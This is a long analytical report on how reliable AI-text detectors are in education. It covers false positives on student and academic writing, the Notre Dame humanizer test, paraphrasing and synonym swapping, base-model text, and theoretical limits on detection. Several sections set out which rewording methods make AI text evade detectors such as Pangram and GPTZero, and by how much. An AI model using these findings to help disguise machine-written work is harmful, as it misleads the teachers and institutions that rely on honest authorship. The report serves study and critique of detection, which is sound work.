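Extra text in an uploaded student file can change a detector's verdict. According to the appendix, the researchers removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from the documents before running the detectors. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total, and 865 of them went from AI to non-AI. Some of those applicants may have used AI, so the earlier verdicts weren't necessarily all wrong. Even so, text that the applicants didn't write changed far more verdicts than the false positive rates for "AI" would suggest.

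### Why student writing looks harder than web text

The admissions study used two of the best detectors from the web tests and found similarly low rates of false "AI" verdicts, so student writing alone can't explain the poor results elsewhere. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that test collections differ in subject, genre, writing conditions and the models used to generate the AI texts. The studies also use different detectors and count errors differently.

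Originality.ai's results can be roughly compared across tests, because it was in both web tests and in the test by Hadra and colleagues. In the Hadra test, it placed about 91% of the non-hybrid texts correctly. It misplaced 18% of the AI texts, close to the 19% it missed in the Chicago test at the shared threshold, and 4% of the human texts, which matches Epoch AI's result. Its overall accuracy fell to 69% mainly because the Hadra test included hybrids, which neither web test did. Turnitin placed only about 71% of the non-hybrid texts correctly, but it was in neither web test, so there is no web result to compare that with.

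Set questions can also make detection harder. A chatbot will make many of the same points as the class, so a general-purpose detector may be less accurate at telling their answers apart than at telling a personal blog from its AI imitation. Hao argues that the fixed questions in standardised tests make detection easier, because examiners can train a detector on thousands of authentic answers to each one. A lecturer who writes a new question every term can't do this and has to use a general detector.

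Academic conventions reduce the variety further. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, starts from the premise that second-language academic prose is a distinct style with recurring features that make it predictable. This is plausible for detectors that rely on perplexity, but it doesn't hold for all detectors. When Park and colleagues compared academic manuscripts before and after professional editing, the editing changed scores enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. For those seven, a student's choice of words could affect the verdict.

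Nobody knows for certain who wrote most of the coursework students have submitted since 2022. Researchers can use older essays, as Isley and colleagues did, but those can't show how much AI writing a detector misses. They can mix human and AI writing themselves, but Turnitin can object that the mixtures are artificial. Or they can run a detector on current work and report how much it flags, without knowing which flags are right.

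## The 2026 Notre Dame test of light editing and humanizer software

Many students write a draft and then ask a chatbot to improve it. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change text that the user had supplied. If a detector flags such work and the university acts on it, a student may be punished for something the university's own rules allow. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026, Jonathan Karr and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame compared how detectors score human writing polished by AI and AI writing disguised by a humanizer. They concluded that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion does, but their results support a narrower claim.

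### How the test worked

Karr and colleagues collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each abstract. It refined the abstract using only the abstract's text, refined it with the full paper as context, and wrote a new abstract from the paper.

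The researchers ran all 2,568 texts through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, counting any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then put every text, including the human originals, through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, and ran both detectors again.

### Flags on the original abstracts

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals, though a sample of that size is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1%. Other recent results are similar. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, both detectors cleared all 200 human texts from a public benchmark. A third detector, built on the small chat model GPT-5 Nano, flagged 46.7% of the older originals, so the warning against using a chatbot as a detector still seems to hold for small models.

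Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent originals and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with large differences between fields:

| Field, 2023–2025 | Originals flagged, Pangram | Originals flagged, GPTZero | AI-refined abstracts flagged, Pangram | AI-refined abstracts flagged, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
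| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

Karr and colleagues advise institutions to expect more flags outside science and technology. They found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But they calculated this from originals and AI rewrites together, so the result doesn't show that academic vocabulary gets human writing flagged.

In political science and theology, Pangram flagged 40 of the 158 recent original abstracts but none of the 152 older ones. This is evidence against a simple bias, because if Pangram tended to mistake this kind of prose for AI text, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too. The gap between fields also can't be mainly due to Pangram detecting AI text more easily in some of them. It flagged original abstracts about 13 times as often in theology as in chemistry, but refined abstracts only about 1.25 times as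 often.

The most likely explanation is that many of the recent authors in those two fields had used AI. Nobody knows how many, so the 14.9% and 8.9% are not false positive rates. Human academic prose may also have moved closer to the style of chatbots since 2022, and the test can't separate that effect from AI use.

### Flags on AI-refined abstracts

Before humanizing, the detectors flagged these shares of Gemini's versions:

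| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the paper for context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the paper | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

GPTZero missed about 15% of the newly written abstracts, compared with about 1% of the plain AI passages in Epoch AI's test. Length may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI's passages had about 500 words and the texts in this test averaged 180.

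Pangram's higher rate on recent refined abstracts has a partial explanation, which is that some of them probably contained AI wording before Gemini changed anything. Suppose that Pangram kept its flags on the 14.9% of recent abstracts it had already flagged, and flagged the rest at the older rate once Gemini had refined them. The total would be

0.149 + 0.851 × 0.644 ≈ 0.70

or 70%, still ten points short of the actual figure. Light AI use that Pangram had missed in the originals could account for some of the difference.

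These rates don't apply to grammar correction, because the researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and required at least some changes. Those instructions allowed Gemini to rewrite every sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify how light the edits were. A detector that flags the result may be correctly detecting AI wording, even if all the ideas are the author's.

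Raising the threshold would have spared very few of the recent refined abstracts. At least three quarters of them scored above 0.93, well above the 0.5 to 0.75 band that Pangram 3.3, the next version, classes as "moderately AI-assisted". (The company adjusted the scale for that version, so the bands may not fit 3.2 exactly.) Most received the kind of score Pangram gives to text with no human draft behind it. The strict cap that Jabarian and Imas recommend therefore seems to offer little protection when edits are as free as Gemini's.

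Labels for AI assistance also help only if the user sees them. The Decoder reported that Pangram 3.0 showed free users a simplified result that labeled light assistance "Human" and moderate assistance "AI-generated". The company admitted that the boundary between the two was not precise.

In an earlier test of lighter edits, *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran the results through 12 detectors. Most detectors flagged 1% to 8% of the unedited texts. After Llama-2-7B made edits that were meant to be extremely minor, GPTZero flagged 64.7% of the texts, Pangram 42.6% and ZeroGPT 32.3%.

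Llama-2-7B is a small, old model that edited poorly. Each model made 1,200 rewrites at four levels, from extremely minor to major, and Saha and Feizi discarded those that strayed too far from the original meaning. They kept 744 of Llama-2-7B's rewrites, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's, so some of Llama-2-7B's "extremely minor" edits were probably not minor. With the newer models, the average flag rate across the 12 detectors was 25% to 32% instead of 45%, which is still far above the rate for unedited text. The detectors flagged polished paper abstracts least often of the six kinds of writing, so abstracts may not be the worst case.

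Many of the 12 detectors also failed to distinguish minor from major editing. One RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.7% of texts after minor polishing and 52.0% after major polishing. This may be because detectors respond to traces of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, as *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests.

Pangram says that version 4, released in July 2026, can distinguish lightly polished text from fully AI-written text, according to The Decoder. *Pangram 4 review*, from eesel, which runs its own blog posts through the detector, noted that no third party had tested that version at the time. Later outside tests on web pages and mathematical proofs don't settle whether Pangram's claim is true.

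Karr and colleagues also warn that learners of English who use AI for translation face extra risk. They didn't test any translations, but the concern is reasonable. The model card for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as out of scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), so a university can't apply Pangram's published error rates to a student who drafts an essay in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it into English.

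### After the humanizer

Both detectors missed nearly all of the humanized abstracts. Pangram flagged 1.5% of the AI versions based on older papers and 3.4% of those based on recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 4.0% and 3.9%. Pangram had caught 298 of the 306 abstracts that Gemini wrote from the older papers, but it caught none of them after they were humanized.

Once an abstract had been humanized, a flag from Pangram gave no indication of whether a person or Gemini had originally written it. Pangram flagged 11 of the 336 humanized originals from recent papers, and its published scores imply that it also flagged 11 of the 336 humanized abstracts that Gemini had written from those papers.

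The two detectors also stopped confirming each other. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. After humanizing, kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.20 for the older texts and from 0.54 to 0.22 for the recent ones.

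The detectors agreed more often after humanizing because both passed nearly everything. The published rates imply that they agreed on about 77% of the recent texts before humanizing and 95% after it. But chance alone would have produced about 93.6% agreement after humanizing, so the agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.22, or (0.95 − 0.936) ÷ (1 − 0.936). Each detector flagged about 45 of the 1,344 humanized texts, with only about 11 in common, so a lecturer who checked one detector's flag with the other would usually have found no support for it.

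Pangram and GPTZero can agree much more closely on ordinary text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), earlier versions of the two detectors agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 news articles (kappa 0.76). That sample was easier because it contained only articles Pangram had classed as clearly human or clearly AI. Nearly all the disagreements were over articles that Pangram classed as AI and GPTZero classed as human.

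### Whether honest editing is riskier than evasion

The researchers' main claim rests on a comparison between an honest author who doesn't use a humanizer and a cheat who does. Pangram's results for all four combinations look different:

| Text | Flagged without a humanizer | Flagged with a humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstract, refined by AI | 64–80% | 3–4% |
| Abstract written by AI | 97% | 0–3% |

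Pangram was more likely to flag authors who cheated than honest ones when neither used a humanizer. It flagged almost nothing that had been run through a humanizer, regardless of who had written it. Using a humanizer affected the risk of being flagged far more than the share of the work that was the author's own.

Karr and colleagues concede part of this point in the paper's appendix. They count refined abstracts as human work when they report the risk to honest editors, but as AI work when they report how many AI texts escaped detection. They say comparing the two figures as ordinary error rates would be a "category error", and they present their conclusion as one about policy.

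The argument has some force as a point about policy. If a university permits AI polishing but disciplines students based on detector scores, it will accuse some who followed the rules and miss others who used an effective humanizer. But the test doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers used published abstracts rather than essays and did not study any misconduct decisions.

The researchers also did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning or were any good. The humanized texts were on average 27% longer than the versions they came from. In one example, which the researchers' script selected for its sharp drop in scores, the average sentence grew from about 26 words to 62. Sentences that long might make a lecturer suspicious even without a detector.

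Karr and colleagues recommend using a detector, if at all, as one input alongside drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed and the student's explanation of the work. The results support that advice however one interprets the comparison, because a detector's score can't show which changes a chatbot made or whose ideas it reworded.

### The companies' countermeasures

Pangram has published much better results on humanized text. In January 2025, three of its researchers examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them into three tiers by the quality of their output (Masrour, Emi and Spero, *DAMAGE*, 2025). Some of the worst tools inserted invented citations or strings of question marks. Asked to pick the more fluent version, GPT-4o chose the rewrite over the original 26% of the time for the best tier and under 3% of the time for the worst.

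They then tested several detectors on student essays and AI-written counterparts, using each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | AI essays flagged | Humanized AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's baseline model | 100% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| Pangram's model trained on some humanized text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

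Training on humanized text raised Pangram's detection rate by 24 percentage points, but it also made false positives more than 12 times as common. Out of 50,000 honest essays, the retrained model would falsely flag about 1,700 instead of 135. Pangram (2025) says it has internal models that detect humanized text almost perfectly but doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

In the same August 2025 update, Pangram reported detection rates above 90% for all 20 tools it listed. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for Undetectable AI, the humanizer that defeated Pangram almost completely in the Notre Dame test. The DAMAGE study had put Undetectable AI in its worst tier for quality, and Pangram says that most of the humanized text it misses is so garbled that a reader would spot it. That might be true of the Notre Dame abstracts, but nobody assessed their quality.

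Pangram's later announcements suggest that its detector was weaker on humanized text than the August figures imply. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, says that the new version detected humanized text at four times the rate of version 3.1 on an internal test set. If that figure is exact, 3.1 caught at most a quarter of the set. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it said the detector caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as 3.2. By that measure, 3.2, the version in the Notre Dame test, caught at most half. The company may have chosen unusually hard texts, but its figures make a poor result for 3.2 less surprising.

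Humanizers change too, so a detector's result against one may not last. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) audited 11 commercial humanizers using texts and detector scores from a public leaderboard for October 2026. Seven commercial detectors rated Undetectable AI's output, on average, as having a 0.13 probability of being human-written, the lowest of the 11 tools. Earlier that year, the Notre Dame team had found that the same brand's output evaded detection almost completely. The texts, detectors and versions all differed, so both results could be accurate.

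The company reports a detection rate of 98.83% for Pangram 4 across 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder. Independent evidence for earlier versions is mixed. Pangram did well against the humanizer in the Chicago test, but not against the different one in the Notre Dame test. The company also cites a test by Russell and colleagues in which its best model detected 97% of humanized text and GPTZero detected 46%. These tests show that Pangram can detect some humanized text very well, but they don't show that a university can rely on it to detect text from a new humanizer.

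GPTZero has made similar claims with less outside support. Thomas, in *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, calls it the best detector for humanized text, but it did badly on such text in both the Chicago and Notre Dame tests.

Turnitin (2025) announced in August that its detector would also look for text altered by a humanizer. There seems to be no independent test of this feature, so universities have only the company's word that it has reduced the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in accuracy on humanized text before the feature was added.

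### What humanizing does to the facts

An essay rewritten by humanizer software may pass the detector but contain false information. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, dates, names of people and organizations, and passages in quotation marks stayed the same after rewriting. Each of the 11 commercial tools rewrote 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts and news articles. Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such detail, and the tools changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20, depending on the tool.

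Much of the damage was to quotations. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The rest were things like sample phrases, where rewording does little harm. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the texts that contained any, and Undetectable AI did so in 32%.

The checking program made mistakes in both directions. It counted a change from "two decades" to "twenty years" as an error. Another rewrite changed advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program missed this because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. The researchers validated the program with AI systems rather than people, and 20 texts per tool is a small sample. The finding that all 11 tools altered details is better supported than any ranking of the tools.

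Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a tool evaded detectors and how many details it preserved. Factual errors from rewording are also avoidable. An openly available humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in text from US government agencies, although it too reworded most of the quotations.

These errors matter more in coursework than the detector scores might suggest, because a lecturer can check names, dates and quotations, and can show the student where a quotation differs from its source. A wrong quotation doesn't prove that the student used a humanizer, since students also misquote sources without any help. But the lecturer can mark it down without having to prove who, or what, wrote the work.

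## Why rewording works: the 2026 Carnegie Mellon finding on base models

Companies build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text, using a huge collection of writing, mostly by people. They then train it to follow requests and give the kind of answer that people rate highly, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that GPTZero and Pangram judged text from base models overwhelmingly human, but rated text from tuned versions of the same models as far more likely to be AI-written. The detectors therefore seem to respond largely to patterns that come from the second stage of training. Rewording can remove those patterns, but it can also add new ones.

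### The same opening sentences, with and without assistant training

The researchers took 256 passages by people and 256 by AI, including book summaries, news stories and abstracts, and kept only the first sentence of each. Base and tuned versions of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, then continued every sentence. The detectors scored only the continuation, so a human-written opening could not directly affect the score.

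After human openings, the average probability of "human" for Llama-3-8B was:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are average scores, not the share of texts that passed. Pangram's 17.1% could come from extreme scores on every text, with about 17% of them wrong, or from a score near 17% on each one. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B, and for both models after AI-written openings, although continuations scored as slightly more human after human-written openings.

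Models wrote all of these continuations, so a detector of machine writing in general should have flagged both versions. The researchers also gave the tuned models some further training on ordinary web text, with no attempt to evade a detector, and the models regained much of the human score they had lost. This makes it more likely that assistant training caused the difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors primarily detect the statistical effects of assistant training and of the context in which a model writes, rather than AI in general.

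The paper also presents a paraphrasing method based on this finding. The method raised the human scores on both detectors but gradually changed the meaning of the text.

The experiment used only small models, and students almost always use tuned chatbots, so it is better evidence of what the detectors measure than of how often they miss student cheating.

### Other evidence on base models

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found the same pattern in five kinds of writing, including college essays. They compared base and tuned models that continued the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations close in length to the human original. They also removed broken text from the base models, which a detector might have classed as human only because it was odd. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned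 models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. These figures are shares of texts, unlike those in the Carnegie Mellon test.

The researchers also compared the texts without a detector. For each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a large collection of pre-2023 text, then averaged the lengths. Human texts had the longest average runs in all five kinds of writing, followed by texts from base models and then tuned models. Assistant training seems to move a model away from the word sequences that people commonly use. Some of the base models' overlap could be memorized passages, though, in which case the detectors were partly right to call the text human.

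Pangram gives a similar account in *How does Pangram work?* It says that assistant models have to write clearly and helpfully, that training ingrains these preferences, and that its detector classifies a text by who it sounds like. According to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026), Pangram's technical report puts text from base models outside the detector's scope. The company would therefore probably not count the Carnegie Mellon result as a failure.

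Base models do leave traces. *SurfacePrint* (2026) tested a detector that relies on typographic patterns on text from base and tuned versions of five model families. Its average AUROC was 0.771 for base models and 0.917 for tuned ones. Tuning made almost no difference only for Llama-2-7B, perhaps because its 2023 chat format added little structure to the text. Xu and colleagues had left open whether assistant training must leave a visible trace or whether better training could avoid it. For typography, at least, the trace seems to depend on how a company tunes its model.

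A research detector called DivEye did much better. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that it classified text from a base model with 97.33% accuracy, and text from some tuned versions perfectly. The test used 600 texts from eight versions of a model. If each version supplied 75, DivEye made only two errors on the base-model texts, but a sample that small is weak evidence of how it would do on a wider range of writing. The result still suggests that base-model text can be detected. GPTZero and Pangram probably miss this text because it lacks the patterns they were trained to detect.

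### How a modest shift defeats a strict threshold

A rewrite doesn't have to make AI text look fully human to get it past a detector. Suppose that a detector's scores for human texts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for AI texts have the same spread but a mean of 4. To flag only 1% of human texts, the school must set the threshold at about 2.33. The detection rate is then the chance that an AI text scores above 2.33. If Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that chance is

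P(Z > 2.33 − 4) = P(Z > −1.67) ≈ 95%

Now suppose that rewording lowers the average AI score, while the human scores and the threshold stay where they were:

| Average AI score | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

When AI texts score 2 on average, a random AI text still scores higher than a random human text 92% of the time, but most AI texts now fall below the threshold. The school could restore a 95% detection rate by lowering the threshold to about 0.33, but it would then flag 37% of its honest students' essays.

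This may partly explain why Turnitin, which flagged none of the human controls in the 2023 test of six kinds of rewording, also lost the most accuracy. When a detector sets a strict threshold to avoid false accusations, a smaller drop in score is enough for AI text to go undetected.

By the same arithmetic, the typography result's AUROC of 0.771 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 10% at a 1% FPR, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. The traces in base-model text are real, but they would not be much use to a school.

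### What a rewrite replaces

Krishna, Song and colleagues showed early on that paraphrasing defeats detectors, using a paraphrasing model called DIPPER (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) describes their finding that even small changes to wording and sentence structure could sharply lower accuracy while preserving the meaning. Retrieval, the defense they propose, means searching a chatbot's past output for a match with the suspect text. A school can't do this alone because it needs the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot.

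A detector analyzes only the final wording. A person or program that rewrites a passage makes many of the word and sentence choices again, so the rewriter's habits replace the first writer's, while most of the facts, names and examples stay. The effect on the score depends on who or what does the rewriting. A student who rewords a chatbot's paragraph by hand brings in human habits. An ordinary chatbot brings in assistant habits, which a good detector already recognizes. Humanizer software may bring in habits the detector wasn't trained on.

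*IdeaLens* (2026) gives an example of this replacement. The researchers reduced 1,000 documents, half of them labelled human, to outlines, then had the outlines paraphrased to hide the original wording. The paraphrases kept the content well, with 99.2% of the original items closer in meaning to their own paraphrase than to any other. But Pangram 4 rated the paraphrased outlines of almost all the human documents as AI. The researchers' own detector, which is designed to judge where the ideas came from, could still separate the two groups. Pangram's error rates on outlines don't apply to coursework, but the result shows that rewording can make a detector mistake a human's work for AI.

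*Attacking Only Half the Data* reports an attempt to use paraphrasing as a defense, on the idea that a cheat can polish an essay until it passes but can't control what happens when the examiner paraphrases it. The researchers paraphrased 100 human and 100 AI texts five times each and scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for AI texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human ones. This shrank the gap between them from 4.80 to 1.18 and made the detector worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81.

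Replacing single words with synonyms works differently, because no model composes new sentences. In the same paper, a program replaced about a fifth of the words in each text, and the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught at a 1% FPR fell from 74% to 30%. Chatbots favor likely words, so swapping them for less likely synonyms removes much of what Binoculars measures. The AUROC of two trained classifiers hardly changed, probably because they rely more on overall style. But they were already weak, catching less than a quarter of the original AI texts.

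### When rewording makes AI text easier to detect

A rewriter that is itself a tuned model may add more machine habits than it removes. Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen chat model lightly rewrite 200 AI answers from each of two collections to make them look more human, then scored them with five trained classifiers. Instead, AUROC rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although several of the increases were too small to matter. (They report that it never fell, but one classifier's AUROC dropped from 0.990 to 0.951 on one collection.) A second, heavier round of rewriting by the same model brought AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten comparisons, so rewriting by a tuned model doesn't always make text easier to detect.

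*Attacking Only Half the Data* found a similar effect with DIPPER, the specialized paraphraser from 2023. Paraphrasing AI texts raised AUROC for five of nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer of the texts at a fixed 1% false positive rate. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

AUROC can rise while the detection rate falls if paraphrasing makes the AI texts' scores more alike. Suppose the earlier detector, with its threshold of 2.33, scores half of the AI texts around 6 and the other half around 0, the same as human texts. It catches about 50% of the AI texts, and its AUROC is 0.75. If paraphrasing moves all the AI texts to around 2, AUROC rises to 0.92 because nearly all of them now score higher than a typical human text. But the detection rate falls to 37% because most of them are below the threshold.

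The apparent gain also depends on comparing paraphrased AI texts with unparaphrased human ones. When the researchers paraphrased the human texts too, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, up from about 1% at the same thresholds before paraphrasing. The AUROC for Binoculars was then 0.81, lower than before any paraphrasing. The detectors were partly detecting DIPPER's paraphrasing, whether a person or an AI wrote the original text.

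Results can also differ between rewriters. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested several on AI-written Reddit comments. StyleDetect, one of the detectors in the table, compares a text's style with known examples:

| Comments | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC | StyleDetect, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
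| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Rewritten by a small style-transfer model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model, made the comments harder for the two probability-based detectors to catch, while the two specialized rewriters made them easier. StyleDetect showed the opposite pattern, doing best on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases. This suggests they still sounded like an assistant even though they had become less predictable.

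StyleDetect had an advantage because the researchers gave it 100 examples of text from the models that wrote the comments. To check how much this mattered, they gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. That detector scored only 0.75 on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's success. But instructors usually don't know which model a student used, so they wouldn't have such examples.

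A tool built for evasion can lower detectors' scores, which plain paraphrasing often fails to do. Shportko and Verbitsky ran 201 AI texts through commercial rewriting software and measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The F1 score of the detector Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55. A classifier based on RoBERTa fell from 0.76 to 0.66, although the paper describes this as almost no loss. The exact drops are uncertain because the scores before and after rewriting come from different sets of texts, and F1 depends on how much of a set is AI-written.

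### When a model rewrites a person's text

Most of these tests start with AI text, but students also ask chatbots to rewrite their own drafts. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared the two cases directly. They collected 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words: news articles, stories and web pages. Four small open chat models each rewrote every human text, wrote a new text on the same topic, and then rewrote that new text. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 1% FPR on the human originals. The detection rates were:

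| Detector | New AI text | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older classifiers caught less than 3% of the texts in every column.

Rewriting AI text with the same model had little effect, as one would expect if the rewriter has the same habits as the writer. The models also changed their own texts less than human texts, by 0.35 compared with 0.60 on an edit-distance scale from 0 to 1. Some research detectors use this difference to classify a text, by measuring how much a language model changes it when asked to rewrite it.

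The low detection rates for rewritten human text are harder to explain. The models changed more of the wording in these texts, so if only the rewriter's habits mattered, the detectors should have caught most of them. A likely reason is that the content still came from a person. A human reporter's names, details and turns of argument may remain hard for a language model to predict even after another model has reworded the sentences, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both measure how predictable a text is. This can't be the whole explanation, because RADAR is a trained classifier and did just as badly. Perrone and Romano also point out that their design can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the original from that of how heavily the model rewrote it.

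Fast-DetectGPT's results also show the threshold problem in real data. Despite a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.874 on rewritten human text, it caught only 30.8% of those texts at a 1% FPR. The bell-curve example would predict about 24% for the same AUROC.

Commercial detectors may treat such text very differently. In the Notre Dame test, Pangram flagged most of the human abstracts that Gemini had refined. A student who has a chatbot rewrite a draft could therefore pass one detector and fail another.

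### Why retraining helps, and where it may stop helping

Detector makers can respond to a rewriting tool by adding its output, labelled as AI, to their training data. The classifier then learns to recognize the tool's patterns. In the bell-curve example, this would move the average score for the rewritten texts from 2 back toward 4, putting most of them above the threshold again.

Pangram caught far more humanized text after retraining its detector in this way. RADAR's designers took a related approach, training their detector against a paraphraser. That may be why RADAR's detection rate fell only about two percentage points when a model rewrote its own text in the ARB test, although it started much lower than the other two detectors' rates.

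Such training is more likely to carry over to a new tool if the tool resembles the old ones. Pangram argues that new chatbots write much like their predecessors, which would let its detector recognize their text without having trained on it. Some humanizers may also produce similar text, especially if they are built on similar models. But a company that sells humanizers has a reason to change whatever patterns detectors have learned to spot. The retrained detector may also rely on quirks of the tools in its training data that a new tool lacks. Pangram had been training its detector on humanized text for some time when the Notre Dame team found that the detector missed nearly everything from one commercial humanizer.

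Training RADAR against paraphrased AI text did not help it recognize a model's wording when a person had written the original. A detector's makers could add human texts reworded by a model to the training data, but they would have to label them AI or human. If they label them AI, the detector will learn to flag essays that students wrote themselves and had a chatbot improve. If they label them human, it may learn to ignore some of the patterns that distinguish chatbot prose.

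Retraining on a humanizer's output has a similar drawback. It trains the detector to recognize the tool, which a student can use on their own essay as easily as on a chatbot's. A correct flag would then show that software had reworded the essay, but the university would still have to find out who wrote the original.

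## Mathematical limits on detection from the text alone

Retraining can bring a detector closer to the best one possible. But even the best detector will make mistakes if people and chatbots sometimes write the same text, because the wording can't show which of them wrote it. Three theoretical papers analyze this limit. Their main arguments hold, but how much they matter depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. The overlap seems to be tiny for long, unaltered AI text, but nobody has measured it for student work.

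### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources of text are. Suppose that a short-answer question has only four possible wordings, and that students and a chatbot use them at these rates:

| Wording | Students | Chatbot | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 10% |

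Pick any set of wordings and compare how often each source uses one of them. TV is the largest difference that any set gives. Here the best set is C and D, which the chatbot uses 70% of the time and students 30%, so TV is 0.4. Adding up the last column gives the overlap, 0.6, and subtracting that from 1 gives the same answer:

TV = 1 − Σ min(P_human(x), P_AI(x))

where the sum runs over every possible text x.

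A detector that flags C and D catches 70% of the chatbot's answers and wrongly flags 30% of the students'. If half of all answers came from the chatbot, the detector would be wrong 30% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that no detector can have an average error below ½ × (1 − TV) when there are equal numbers of human and AI texts, and here that limit is also 30%. A better algorithm can't lower it, because a student's answer C is identical to a chatbot's answer C.

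### The cap on detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this distance to detectors in general. Setting a threshold amounts to choosing a set of texts to flag, and no set can give a difference larger than TV. Therefore

detection rate − FPR ≤ TV

The same inequality limits AUROC, which is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the FPR. At each FPR, the detection rate can be at most FPR + TV, and never more than 1. That leaves an unreachable triangle in the corner of the graph, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives

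AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.98 | 0.9998 | 99% |

Even the best possible detector may score below these upper bounds. In the four-wording example, the bound on AUROC is 0.82, but the best achievable value is 0.75.

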